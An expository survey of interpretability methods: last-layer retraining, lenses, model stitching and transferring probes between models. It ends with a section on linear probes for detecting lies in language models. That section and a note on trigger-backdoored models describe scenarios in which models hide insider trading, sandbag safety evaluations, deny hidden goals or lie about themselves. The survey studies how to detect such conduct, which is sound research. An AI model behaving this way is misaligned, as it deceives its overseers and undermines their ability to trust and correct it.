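For example, suppose an input has entries x1 and x2, the backbone computes the single feature x1 + x2, and the correct answer is 2·x1 + 2·x2. The only training input is (1, 0), with the answer 2.

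- If only the final layer learns, v becomes 2 and the network is right for every input.
- If v starts at 0 and both parts learn in very small steps, the backbone's weights go from (1, 1) to about (1.60, 1), and v goes to about 1.25. The training answer is right, because 1.25 × 1.60 = 2. But for the input (0, 1) the network outputs 1.25 instead of 2.

Starting the second case with v = 2 avoids the problem, because the error is already zero and training leaves the backbone unchanged. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the final layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved average accuracy by 1 point on familiar data and by 10 points after a distribution shift. It also changed the features 10 to 100 times less.

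The theory assumes that the pretrained features are good and that the shifted inputs vary in directions the training data doesn't cover. When the backbone was weaker or the shift was small, ordinary fine-tuning could beat a linear layer on the shifted data too. Real backbones aren't linear, but in the experiments fine-tuning changed the features of familiar images more than those of shifted ones, as the theory predicted.

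### Retraining against misleading cues

A new final layer can also keep the old labels and learn from different data. Waterbirds is a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, in which a network has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training data, 95% of the birds have a matching background:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

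A network can do well on these images by looking mostly at the background. Researchers call such a cue a spurious correlation and measure its effect by the network's accuracy on the worst-performing of the four groups.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, corrected for the cue as follows:

1. Take a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tune it on the unbalanced training images.
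2. Discard its final layer and freeze the rest.
3. From held-out images, select equally many from each of the four groups.
4. Fit a logistic regression to their activation vectors, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Repeat this for ten balanced selections and average the weights.

They did the same for three other datasets, using BERT for the two that contain text. Accuracies are in per cent, and averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

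| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group, old layer | Worst group, new layer | Average, old layer | Average, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (blond hair) | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (contradictions between sentences) | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

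Accuracy on the worst groups rose greatly on most tasks, but average accuracy fell somewhat because the cue helps with most inputs. The results were competitive with group DRO, a method that trains the whole network and requires a group label for every training example.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the backbone had learned the right features but the old layer weighted them badly. Their best evidence is that the original network, with its old layer, improved from 73.8% to 93.7% accuracy in the worst group when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. They also found that the logits for a full image were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and for the background alone. The old layer was apparently adding a useful score for the bird to a misleading one for the background, and new weights can change that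 balance.

### Limits of last-layer retraining

The useful features may come from pretraining rather than from the task. On Waterbirds, a new final layer on an ImageNet backbone that had never been trained on the benchmark reached 88.7% accuracy in the worst group. Without ImageNet pretraining, retraining the final layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. The network learned more from the task on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 85.0% without pretraining and 73.1% with ImageNet features alone. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that backbones with better accuracy on the original data generally did better after retraining too.

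Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or truck, where the digit always predicted the vehicle. A new final layer trained to recognise the vehicle did about as well on this network as on one trained only on the digits, where it reached 61.4%. The first network therefore showed no sign of having learned about vehicles. When the digit predicted the vehicle only 99% of the time, the vehicle became much easier to decode.

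Reweighting existing features has limits even in a large pretrained network. ImageNet classifiers tend to recognise objects by texture. When an image had the shape of one object and the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 chose the shape 21% of the time. Retraining its final layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, but a whole network trained on those images chose the shape 81% of the time.

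Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated reports that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples for both training and retraining. Retraining tended to raise the worst group's accuracy only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and lowered it when they were worse balanced. Neural collapse could not explain the gains, because the features had not collapsed on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training.

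Methods that seemed to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to held-out examples that the original network got wrong. Hill and colleagues also found that retraining only the final layer at a given group ratio worked about as well as training the whole network at that ratio. This fits the view that the backbone's features survive unbalanced training, but it means that the improvement comes from the balanced data rather than the retraining procedure.

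A higher score in the worst group can also have a simpler cause than better use of the right feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, coloured patches appeared next to 46% of benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. To get the missing group for refitting and testing, they added patches to images of malignant lesions. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

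| Group | Old layer | New layer |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch added | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |

The old layer missed malignant lesions about equally often with and without a patch, so the patch can't be the main reason for those errors. A more likely reason is that the training data had more than seven benign images for every malignant one. Training on balanced data made the new layer more likely to classify a lesion as malignant, which also explains why it made more errors on benign lesions without a patch.

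Le and colleagues also found that some individual units the new layer still relied on responded to the lesion when it was alone and to the patch when there was one. This evidence comes from activation maps, whose reliability is disputed. A linear layer can reduce such a unit's weight or partly cancel it with other units, but it can't change what the unit responds to. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) supports the general concern that frozen representations can contain misleading features. In its experiments, removing such features from image representations improved linear classifiers' accuracy on the worst-performing group.

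The last layer may also have lost features that earlier layers still contain. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) trained the new classifier on features selected from all layers. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. On another set of skin images, it rose from 67.3% to 69.7%, though results there varied by about that much between runs. Most of the selected features still came from the later layers.

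Still, the last layer is a sensible place to start when balanced data are scarce. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues reached 93.1% by retraining only the final layer on the balanced images, but 35.6% by training all layers from scratch on the same images.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Instead of fitting a new readout, researchers can use the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies a language model's own output head to the vector after layer ℓ, following the model's final normalisation:

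logits = W · norm(h(ℓ))

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so this is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. A sensible prediction suggests that the layer already stores information about the next token in directions that the head uses.

A failure of the logit lens is harder to interpret. Suppose the head's rows are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". Layer 10 stores the evidence for "cat" in the second entry and the evidence for "dog" in the first, and a later layer swaps them. At layer 10, the logit lens predicts "dog" whenever the model is about to output "cat". A linear probe trained on layer 10 could easily recover the right answer.

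The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for such changes. It fits a matrix A and an offset c for each layer, so that the vector suits the head better:

logits = W · norm(A(ℓ)h(ℓ) + c(ℓ))

In the example, A would swap the two entries back. If the tuned lens works where the plain lens fails, the layer probably contained the information in different coordinates. If both fail, the later layers may still have to compute the answer, or the information may be in a form that no such map can extract.

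The fitted map also depends on its training text. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparse Readout Prism*, mainly with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how small changes to a middle layer affect the final vector and averages the result over many texts. They fitted one lens on English text and another on Chinese, then applied both to the same activation vectors. When Qwen3.5-9B was asked in Chinese for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" at layer 26 and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London at the same layer.

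In Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens for 64% to 100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. Lenses fitted on different texts in the same language gave different top tokens for only 1% to 10%. A method closer to the tuned lens had the same problem in Qwen3.5-9B, where the top tokens differed 24% to 94% of the time.

If the choice of fitting text can change the language of the tokens obtained from a model's middle layers, those tokens alone can't show which language the model computes in. Other researchers had treated English tokens from the middle layers of a model reading Chinese as evidence that the model computes in English. The later layers are non-linear and treat different inputs differently, so there may be no single linear map that describes the change of coordinates for all text, and a fitted lens describes an average over the corpus used to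 fit it.

### Output heads rebuilt from sparse features

To compare lenses that predict different tokens, He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the output head. The autoencoder approximates each token's row as the average row plus a weighted sum of at most 256 learned features. Words with related meanings can share features, even across languages. When the English and Chinese lenses chose different tokens, the same feature contributed most to both choices in 44% of cases in Qwen3.5-9B and about 60% in Ministral-3-8B. In one such case, the tokens were "London" and its Chinese equivalent.

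These comparisons are useful only if the features describe the head well. He and colleagues therefore rebuilt the whole head from the features alone and attached it to the unchanged backbone. They measured how much of the original rows' variance the rebuilt rows captured, and how often the two heads ranked the same token first on text not used to train the autoencoder.

| Model | Variance captured | Same top token |
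|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 89% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 85% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89% | 75% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 83% | 74% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 83% | 33% |

Similar weights evidently don't guarantee similar predictions. In Gemma-4-E2B, a larger dictionary with more features per token raised the variance captured from 71% to 83% but lowered agreement from 62% to 33%. If r is the error in a token's row, the error in its logit is h·r. Even a small r can matter if it points in a direction where h is large, but an r perpendicular to h has no effect.

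Agreement is also higher when the original head's top token leads by a wide margin. On ordinary web text, the rebuilt Qwen heads kept the original top token 82% to 84% of the time. This rose to between 97% and 100% when that token's logit was at least 2 above the runner-up's. A rebuilt head can therefore be a poor guide to a model's close decisions even if it reproduces the clear ones well.

### How a good refit can mislead

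He and colleagues compared the new layer's answers with the old one's, but most refitting experiments compare the new layer's answers only with the correct labels. As in the XOR example, the new layer may rely on features that the old one ignored. On Waterbirds, an auditor who saw only the retrained layer's 92.9% might conclude that the network recognises birds on any background, even though the same network misclassified a quarter of the worst group with its original layer.

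Refitting can also hide what a readout depends on. Fu and colleagues identified four directions that helped to distinguish sleep stages in one EEG dataset, then removed them from a model's activation vectors for a second dataset. A classifier already fitted to the second dataset did much worse without them. Refitting it on the remaining directions recovered most of the loss, leaving its score only 0.8 to 2.2 points lower than after removing four random directions. An auditor who refits the probe after each deletion could therefore miss how much the original readout relied on the deleted information.

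A poor refit can also mislead by making a network look worse than it is. For example, Saurez and colleagues trained a non-linear head for modular division, and anyone who replaced it with a linear one would badly underestimate the network.

The grey-background test on Waterbirds avoided these problems by keeping the original readout and changing only the input.

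## Exchanging layers and probes between networks

Reusing a readout from another network instead of fitting a new one would save labelled data and let different teams build the parts separately. But a readout attached directly to a different network normally fails, even when the two networks make identical predictions.

### The same function in different coordinates

Suppose network A computes a last activation vector h and has the readout W. In network B, the vector for the same input is always h′ = Rh, where R is an invertible matrix. B gives the same answers as A if its readout is WR⁻¹, because

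WR⁻¹h′ = WR⁻¹Rh = Wh

For example, suppose R rotates vectors by 90 degrees, turning (x, y) into (−y, x). If A computes (2, 1) for a photograph of a cat, B computes (−1, 2).

| Readout and backbone | Row for "cat" | Row for "dog" | Logits for cat and dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's readout on A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 and 1 |
| A's readout on B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −1 and 2 |
| B's readout, WR⁻¹, on B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 2 and 1 |

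With A's readout, B classifies the cat as a dog. Probes have the same problem. A probe with weights (1, −1) gives A's vector a score of 1, but it would need weights (1, 1) to give B's vector the same score.

Training doesn't favour one set of coordinates, because it starts from random weights and the loss depends only on the output. The units of a ReLU layer can be reordered, as in the XOR example, but the layer can be rotated in only a few ways. A residual stream can be both reordered and rotated.

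Stretching the coordinates affects probes and steering vectors differently. Suppose network B's hidden vectors are network A's with the first entry doubled. A's probe (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores on B, but adding the steering vector (1, 1) in A corresponds to adding (2, 1) in B. A rotation changes probes and steering vectors in the same way.

When the networks' vectors have different lengths, R has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead fit a map in the reverse direction, h_A ≈ Mh_B + c. The score of A's probe w is then

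w·h_A ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B + w·c

so Mᵀw is the probe to use on B. The last term is a constant, which affects the cut-off but not the AUROC.

### Joining two networks with a fitted map

Model stitching tests whether a simple map is enough to connect two networks:

1. Take the early layers of network B and the later layers of network A, and freeze both.
2. Put a small linear map between them.
3. Train only this map on A's task.
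4. Compare the combined network's error on new inputs with A's original error. The increase is the stitching penalty.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used it to test whether good networks learn similar representations. The penalty was at most 3 percentage points for small-image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. It was at most 5 points for ImageNet networks when one was trained with labels and the other used labels only to train its final classifier.

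A better front could improve another network. Early layers trained on 25,000 images lowered the error of a network trained on 10,000, and layers from a wider network helped a narrower one. As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained front to a trained back. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the map wasn't learning the task by itself. Retraining the whole back would be a poor test, because a retrained back can do well even on a random front.

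Language models have been harder to combine. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. The table gives the average loss per token, where lower is better.

| Models | Small model | Large model | Small front, large back | Large front, small back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
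| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

No combination beat the small model alone. When the small Gemma model supplied the front layers, the large model's perplexity rose to about 2.5 times its normal value. These maps were trained to match activation vectors instead of minimising the prediction loss, so maps trained to minimise that loss might have done better. But the results don't support the idea that engineers can upgrade a language model by swapping in half of a larger one.

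### When a stitch works for the wrong reason

A stitch just before the final layer is a weak test of similarity. The combined readout is

W(Sh + c) = (WS)h + Wc

where S and c are the fitted map. This is an ordinary linear readout of h. If the rows of W are linearly independent, training S can produce any linear readout, so the stitch succeeds whenever the classes are linearly decodable from the front network. How that network recognised them makes no difference.

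In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues fitted a matrix to map a base model's hidden layer to the last layer of its fine-tuned version, then applied the fine-tuned head. With the text model RoBERTa, this beat a linear probe on all seven datasets. On HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 96.8%, compared with 81.3% for the probe and 100% for full fine-tuning. On a test of recognising emotions, the scores were 66.0%, 58.9% and 91.4%. By the same algebra, the matrix and head together are still a linear readout, so the advantage must come from how they were fitted or from the choice of layer, as the matrix could use the best layer while the probe read only the last.

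Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) show in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* that a successful stitch can be misleading. They trained one network on ordinary photographs of ten classes and another on the same photographs with an added pixel whose colour gave away the class. Without the pixel, the second network did little better than guessing. Yet when they stitched its later layers to the back of the ordinary network and tested the stitched network on images with the pixel, its predictions largely agreed with the ordinary network's. Smith and colleagues had reported the same problem earlier in 2025.

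Matching the activation vectors directly, instead of training the map on the task, didn't solve this problem, so Athanasiadis and colleagues designed a stricter test. They started with random noise and adjusted it until the front network gave it almost the same activation vector as a real photograph. They then trained the map on these artificial images, using the ordinary network's responses to them as the targets. If the two networks ignore the same details, the ordinary network should respond similarly to the artificial images and the real photographs. If the front network uses only the pixel, the artificial image may contain nothing that the ordinary network would classify as a cat.

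Under this test, agreement with the pixel-reading network quickly fell to chance at deeper layers. Agreement fell less with a network that differed only in its starting weights. The experiments cover only image classifiers, and there is no independent measure of how similar two networks are.

Auditors therefore can't treat a stitched system's accuracy on familiar data as evidence that the new part uses the same cues as the old one. They also need to test the system on data where likely shortcuts are missing or misleading.

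### Building shared coordinates

Relative representations avoid the need to fit a map between two networks. Moschella and colleagues proposed them in 2023. The idea is to choose a set of anchor inputs and describe every other input by the similarity of its activation vector to each anchor's vector:

r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_k)))

A readout trained on r(x) can then be attached to another network that describes its inputs with the same anchors. Rotating all the vectors doesn't change the similarities, because rotation preserves angles. If h(x) = (2, 1) and the anchors have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), the similarities are 0.89 and 0.95, both before and after a 90-degree rotation. But tripling the first entry of every vector changes both similarities to about 0.99, so a readout trained on the original similarities could fail.

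Exchanging layers and probes between networks depends on how the networks differ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models approximately match up to a rotation. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on the error of a network stitched together from parts of two others, based on how closely the similarities between pairs of inputs match in those two networks.

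Another option is to train the new network to use the old one's coordinates. Suppose a photo-search service stores one vector for each of its photographs. It finds matches by comparing the vector of a new photograph with the stored ones. Replacing the encoder, the network that computes these vectors, would normally mean processing the whole collection again. Shen and colleagues proposed backward-compatible training for this problem in 2020. The new encoder learns with two classifiers at once:

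loss = loss with a new classifier + λ × loss with the old, frozen classifier

The second term pushes the new vectors towards positions where the old classifier can classify them correctly, and λ sets the term's weight. The upgrade is worthwhile without reprocessing if searching the old vectors with new ones gives more accurate matches than searching them with old ones did. The drawback is that the new encoder has to work with distinctions the old one made, some of which may have been poor.

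When every version of a model is trained with the same fixed classifier, compatibility doesn't depend on any one old encoder, and the classes are no longer randomly rotated from one version to the next. Biondi and colleagues developed this approach in several papers, including ones from 2024 and 2026. In *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, Bagheri (2026) credits them with formal criteria for when one model can replace another. He also credits Gygli and colleagues (2021) with showing that engineers can recombine compatible backbones and heads directly, even across architectures.

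A fixed classifier specifies only part of the representation. A simplex for ten classes spans nine dimensions, so it does not affect the other 503 dimensions of a 512-dimensional vector. Two networks may agree on the ten classes and still represent unfamiliar objects or details within a class in incompatible ways.

### Exchanging readout rules between tabular models

Some readouts fail on another backbone even when differences in coordinates can't be the cause. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson et al., 2026) examines three pretrained transformers for tables, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra. Each takes labeled rows as input and predicts the labels of other rows without training on the new table. All three have accuracies between 85% and 86% across 49 datasets.

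Biloš and colleagues looked for simple rules that reproduce each model's predictions. For TabPFNv2 and Mitra, the best rule was a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the attention each row receives at a late layer. For TabICLv2, the best rule averaged the last activation vectors of each class and chose the class with the nearest average.

They then applied each rule to the other backbones. They also tried a vote among the five nearest neighbours and a newly fitted linear head. Accuracies are in per cent:

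| Backbone | Model's own output | Attention vote | Nearest class average | Five nearest neighbours | New linear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 52.3 | 54.7 | 61.7 |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4 | 47.0 | 85.4 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| Mitra | 86.0 | 81.5 | 76.9 | 78.9 | 77.6 |

TabPFNv2 lost 33 points when it used TabICLv2's rule, and TabICLv2 lost 40 with the attention vote. A new linear head almost matched TabICLv2's own output but failed on TabPFNv2, where it scored 58.2% on a subset of 42 datasets. A small non-linear head added only about 1.6 points. Mitra was less sensitive, losing 9 points with class averages.

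The class-average rule fails on TabPFNv2 because the last-layer vectors don't form a suitable cluster for each class. The classes were easier to read at layer 9, where a linear probe scored 78%. In TabICLv2, attention never concentrates on a few rows, so the attention weights provide little information for a weighted vote. Rotated coordinates can't explain these failures, because the class averages come from the backbone's own vectors, and rotating all of those vectors leaves every distance unchanged.

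The experiment exchanged simple rules that imitate the models' readouts, not the models' own final layers, so it doesn't measure how well a real final layer would work after a fitted map. It shows that equally accurate backbones can need different kinds of readout, and that one backbone may have no good linear readout at its last layer.

### Specifying an interface before training

Most of these methods start from existing networks. In a single-author proposal from November 2026, the independent researcher Bagheri suggested that engineers publish an interface specification before anyone trains the networks. It would state where one network passes a vector to another, what the vector means, which vectors are valid and what the receiving network must be able to compute from them. Developers could choose their own architectures and training methods.

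The simplest test used eight networks with 2,816 parameters each. They had to recall the value paired with a key, and passed the information through a vector of four numbers. Four networks learned only the task. The other four also learned to give the four numbers a meaning set in advance. All eight reached 100% accuracy. When Bagheri moved vectors between networks in the same group, accuracy stayed at 100% in the group with the preset meaning and fell to 36% in the other group.

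In another test, the sending network computed (s + r₁) mod 4, and the receiver had to add a number r₂ that the sender did not have. On a scale from 0 for a corrupted input to 1 for the receiver's normal performance, exchanged vectors scored 0.84 and corrupted ones 0.05. The exchanged vectors could not have contained the finished answer, so the receivers were computing with them.

Bagheri also trained ten ResNets and, later, ten ConvNeXts on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Exchanges between the two architectures stayed within a preset limit, measured against an ideal vector built from the specification. A replacement part may still work less well than the original. In a separate test with four networks of each type, the ConvNeXts' score fell from 0.48 to 0.36 with vectors from ResNets, though the ResNets' score rose from 0.39 to 0.47 with vectors from ConvNeXts.

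The tests were small, and most used artificial tasks whose intermediate states are easy to define. Bagheri amended the CIFAR-100 evaluation plan after looking at one pair of models, and didn't run a like-for-like comparison with fixed classifiers. Maps fitted after training also worked well in some tests. The results are a good reason to agree on meanings in advance, but it is unclear who could specify the meanings of the thousands of features in a language model's residual stream.

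### Reusing a probe after the model changes

An auditor might hope to reuse a probe when a developer updates the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this with probes for harmful requests. The study fitted each probe to a base model, then applied it unchanged to two models derived from it, the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model. Distillation here meant training the base model on text written by a stronger model. The study fitted the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe requests also use alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

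The table gives AUROC on kinds of prompt held out from fitting:

| Base model | Base model | Distilled, old probe | Distilled, new probe | Chat, old probe | Chat, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

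The old probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models, and refitting them helped only slightly, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. A turn of this size has little effect on performance. If each class forms a round cloud, turning the probe by an angle θ multiplies the separation between the classes by cos θ. For the distilled Qwen2.5-14B, the angle was 31 degrees and the factor 0.86, which would lower the AUROC from 0.923 to about 0.89. The actual value was 0.903. The old probes generally did better than the formula predicts, possibly because part of the turn was in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

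The probes raised more false alarms on the distilled models, even though their AUROC stayed stable. Tsatsos also tested the probes on harmless but dangerous-sounding requests from another benchmark. At their default cut-off, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. The probes may transfer well partly because they respond to wording, which is the same for every model. A classifier given only the text reached an AUROC of 0.73 on XSTest.

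All these successors came from the model the probe was fitted to. Tsatsos cites 2024 work on models trained to misbehave when the input contains a trigger. The directions that detected the trigger in one model also worked in other models with the same base, but not in models with a different base.

### Carrying a probe to an unrelated model

Applying a probe to an unrelated model requires fitting a map from that model's vectors to those of the model the probe was fitted to. Chen and colleagues mapped the vectors of Pythia 160M to those of Pythia 70M, then applied probes fitted to the 70M model. Averaged over eight datasets, these probes were about as accurate as probes fitted directly to the 160M model. But the two models belong to the same family and were trained on the same data.

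Sadeghi and Becker tested a harder case, using models from different companies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B). They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts without labels for truthfulness or sentiment, then transferred probes for these two properties between all pairs of models. Measured by AUROC, the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over chance that the receiving model's own probe had. For example, if a model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, a transferred probe that keeps 85% of its advantage over 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.90.

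Steering vectors transferred less well than probes. The transferred vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and in 11 of 12 comparisons they kept a smaller share than the probe did. Sadeghi and Becker interpret this as a tendency, because nine of the comparisons were inconclusive by criteria they had set in advance. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text.

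These results are encouraging for an auditor who has labelled examples for one model and only ordinary text for another. But a drop in AUROC from 0.97 to 0.90 can mean many more false alarms, and the auditor can't measure the drop without some labelled examples for the new model.

### What a modular system must specify

An interface needs to define the exchange point by what the network has computed so far, because different networks can have computed different things by the same layer. In Bagheri's tests, reading the vector after block 2 worked in two-block networks. In four-block networks, doing so gave an average score of only 0.69 and a worst score of 0.19, even when the vector went back into the network that produced it. Reading the vector after the final block restored good performance.

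The specification also has to cover every property the receiving part needs. Bagheri trained networks to preserve four properties but gave only three of them a shared meaning. After an exchange, the receiver recovered those three with 95% accuracy and the fourth with 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Each network's own vectors still contained all four properties.

The scale and valid range of the vectors also matter. Sadeghi and Becker report that the average within-class variance per vector entry was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so a cut-off or steering strength set in one model's raw units would be meaningless in the other. Bagheri found that changing a vector in ways the agreed decoder couldn't detect raised the receiver's squared error from 0.0085 to as much as 0.0266. What a decoder reads from a vector therefore doesn't fully determine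 whether the receiving network can handle it.

### What to retest when a part changes

Testing only the changed part can hide a failure elsewhere. When Biloš and colleagues disabled the component that summarises each row in TabICLv2, a newly fitted probe on the resulting vectors was still 75% accurate, down from 81%. The old probe's accuracy fell to 56%, and the model's own accuracy fell by 28 points. The vectors still held most of the information, but the later layers could no longer use it properly. Refitting the probe hid much of the damage, as it did with Fu and colleagues' sleep data.

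Similarity between representations is also a poor guide to which layers can be safely removed. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared two ways of choosing layers to remove from Qwen3-8B. Removing the layer chosen by representation similarity raised perplexity by 9.6%, while removing the layer chosen by how little the output changed when two layers were swapped raised it by 2.5%. When three layers were removed, the increases were 24.3% and 10.2%.

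The type of swap used to choose which layers to remove can also matter. In Qwen3-8B, removing layers chosen by exchanging two layers' positions did much less damage than removing layers chosen by copying one layer over another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests led to equally damaging removals. Garcia therefore recommends running both tests on the model in question.

A change in how the model runs can affect a probe as well. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes a test of probes across numerical precisions and batch sizes, two settings that operators often change to save money. The following checks cover the main kinds of change:

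| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or distilling the backbone | The old probe's AUROC and its false alarms at the cut-off in use, compared with a refitted probe |
| Moving to an unrelated backbone | The fitted map on texts about the property of interest, then the carried probe on labelled examples |
| Exchanging a head or a stack of later layers | The whole system against the original, including inputs without the likely shortcuts |
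| Removing or reordering layers | The final output, and all later probes with their old weights |
| Changing precision or batch size | Probe scores on a fixed set of inputs, especially those near the cut-off |

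## Tests of probes for truth and deception

One model's lie can match another model's honest answer word for word. Auditors would gain most from a probe in such cases, because no reader could tell the two apart from the text. Probes are also hard to test here, because the correct label depends on what the model itself represents as true.

Most studies define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a model that repeats a wrong date it learned in training is mistaken rather than lying. Probes can classify simple statements that researchers put in a prompt as true or false, but this doesn't show that they can detect when a model knowingly states a falsehood.

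### Why lies are hard to label

Researchers can't look up what a model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact:

- The conversation states the fact, for example in the output of a tool.
- The model states the fact once researchers remove the pressure or incentive that made it answer otherwise.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning the fact.

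Lies that can be labeled from the text alone are the easiest to use in tests of probes, but a monitor that reads only the text can catch them too. Other statements, such as "I have no hidden goal", can't be labeled without knowing which model produced them.

To get labelled examples of such denials, researchers build model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular flaw. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) warn in *Did you lie?* that these models may not be lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the sentence as a reflex. Their survey of seven families of published model organisms found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Cooney and colleagues add that showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases whose lies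 they already have some way to detect.

### Training on instructions to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained on instructions instead of verified lies. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, and Cooney and colleagues describe the method:

1. Insert the same factual statement as the model's answer to two prompts, one telling it to act as an honest person and the other as a dishonest one.
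2. Save the activation vectors of the statement's tokens, except the last five. The text might stop at "The blue whale is the", before it has said anything true or false.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction the model received.
4. Score a new answer by averaging the probe's output over its tokens.

The two texts are identical, so the probe has to rely on the instruction's effect on later activation vectors. The test scenarios were much more complex than the training facts. In some, a model hid insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation, and the AUROC on such datasets was above 0.96. On a role-playing test, the probe detected 96% of deceptive answers at a cut-off meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

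Cooney and colleagues found that the second figure depended on how the code set the cut-off. It used the scores of individual tokens, although the method uses an average for each answer. With the cut-off corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC. Natarajan and colleagues also cite tests in which such probes flagged fiction and harmless role-play, so the probes may partly detect any departure from plain factual answers.

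### Lies of other kinds

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025, collects lies with different motives and subjects. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) took probes fitted to other labelled lies and tested them on four parts of this collection. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at about two-thirds of the model's depth. For the last column, the paper fitted a new probe to half of each part and tested it on the other half.

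| Part | What the model lies about | Transferred linear probe | Probe fitted to the same part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

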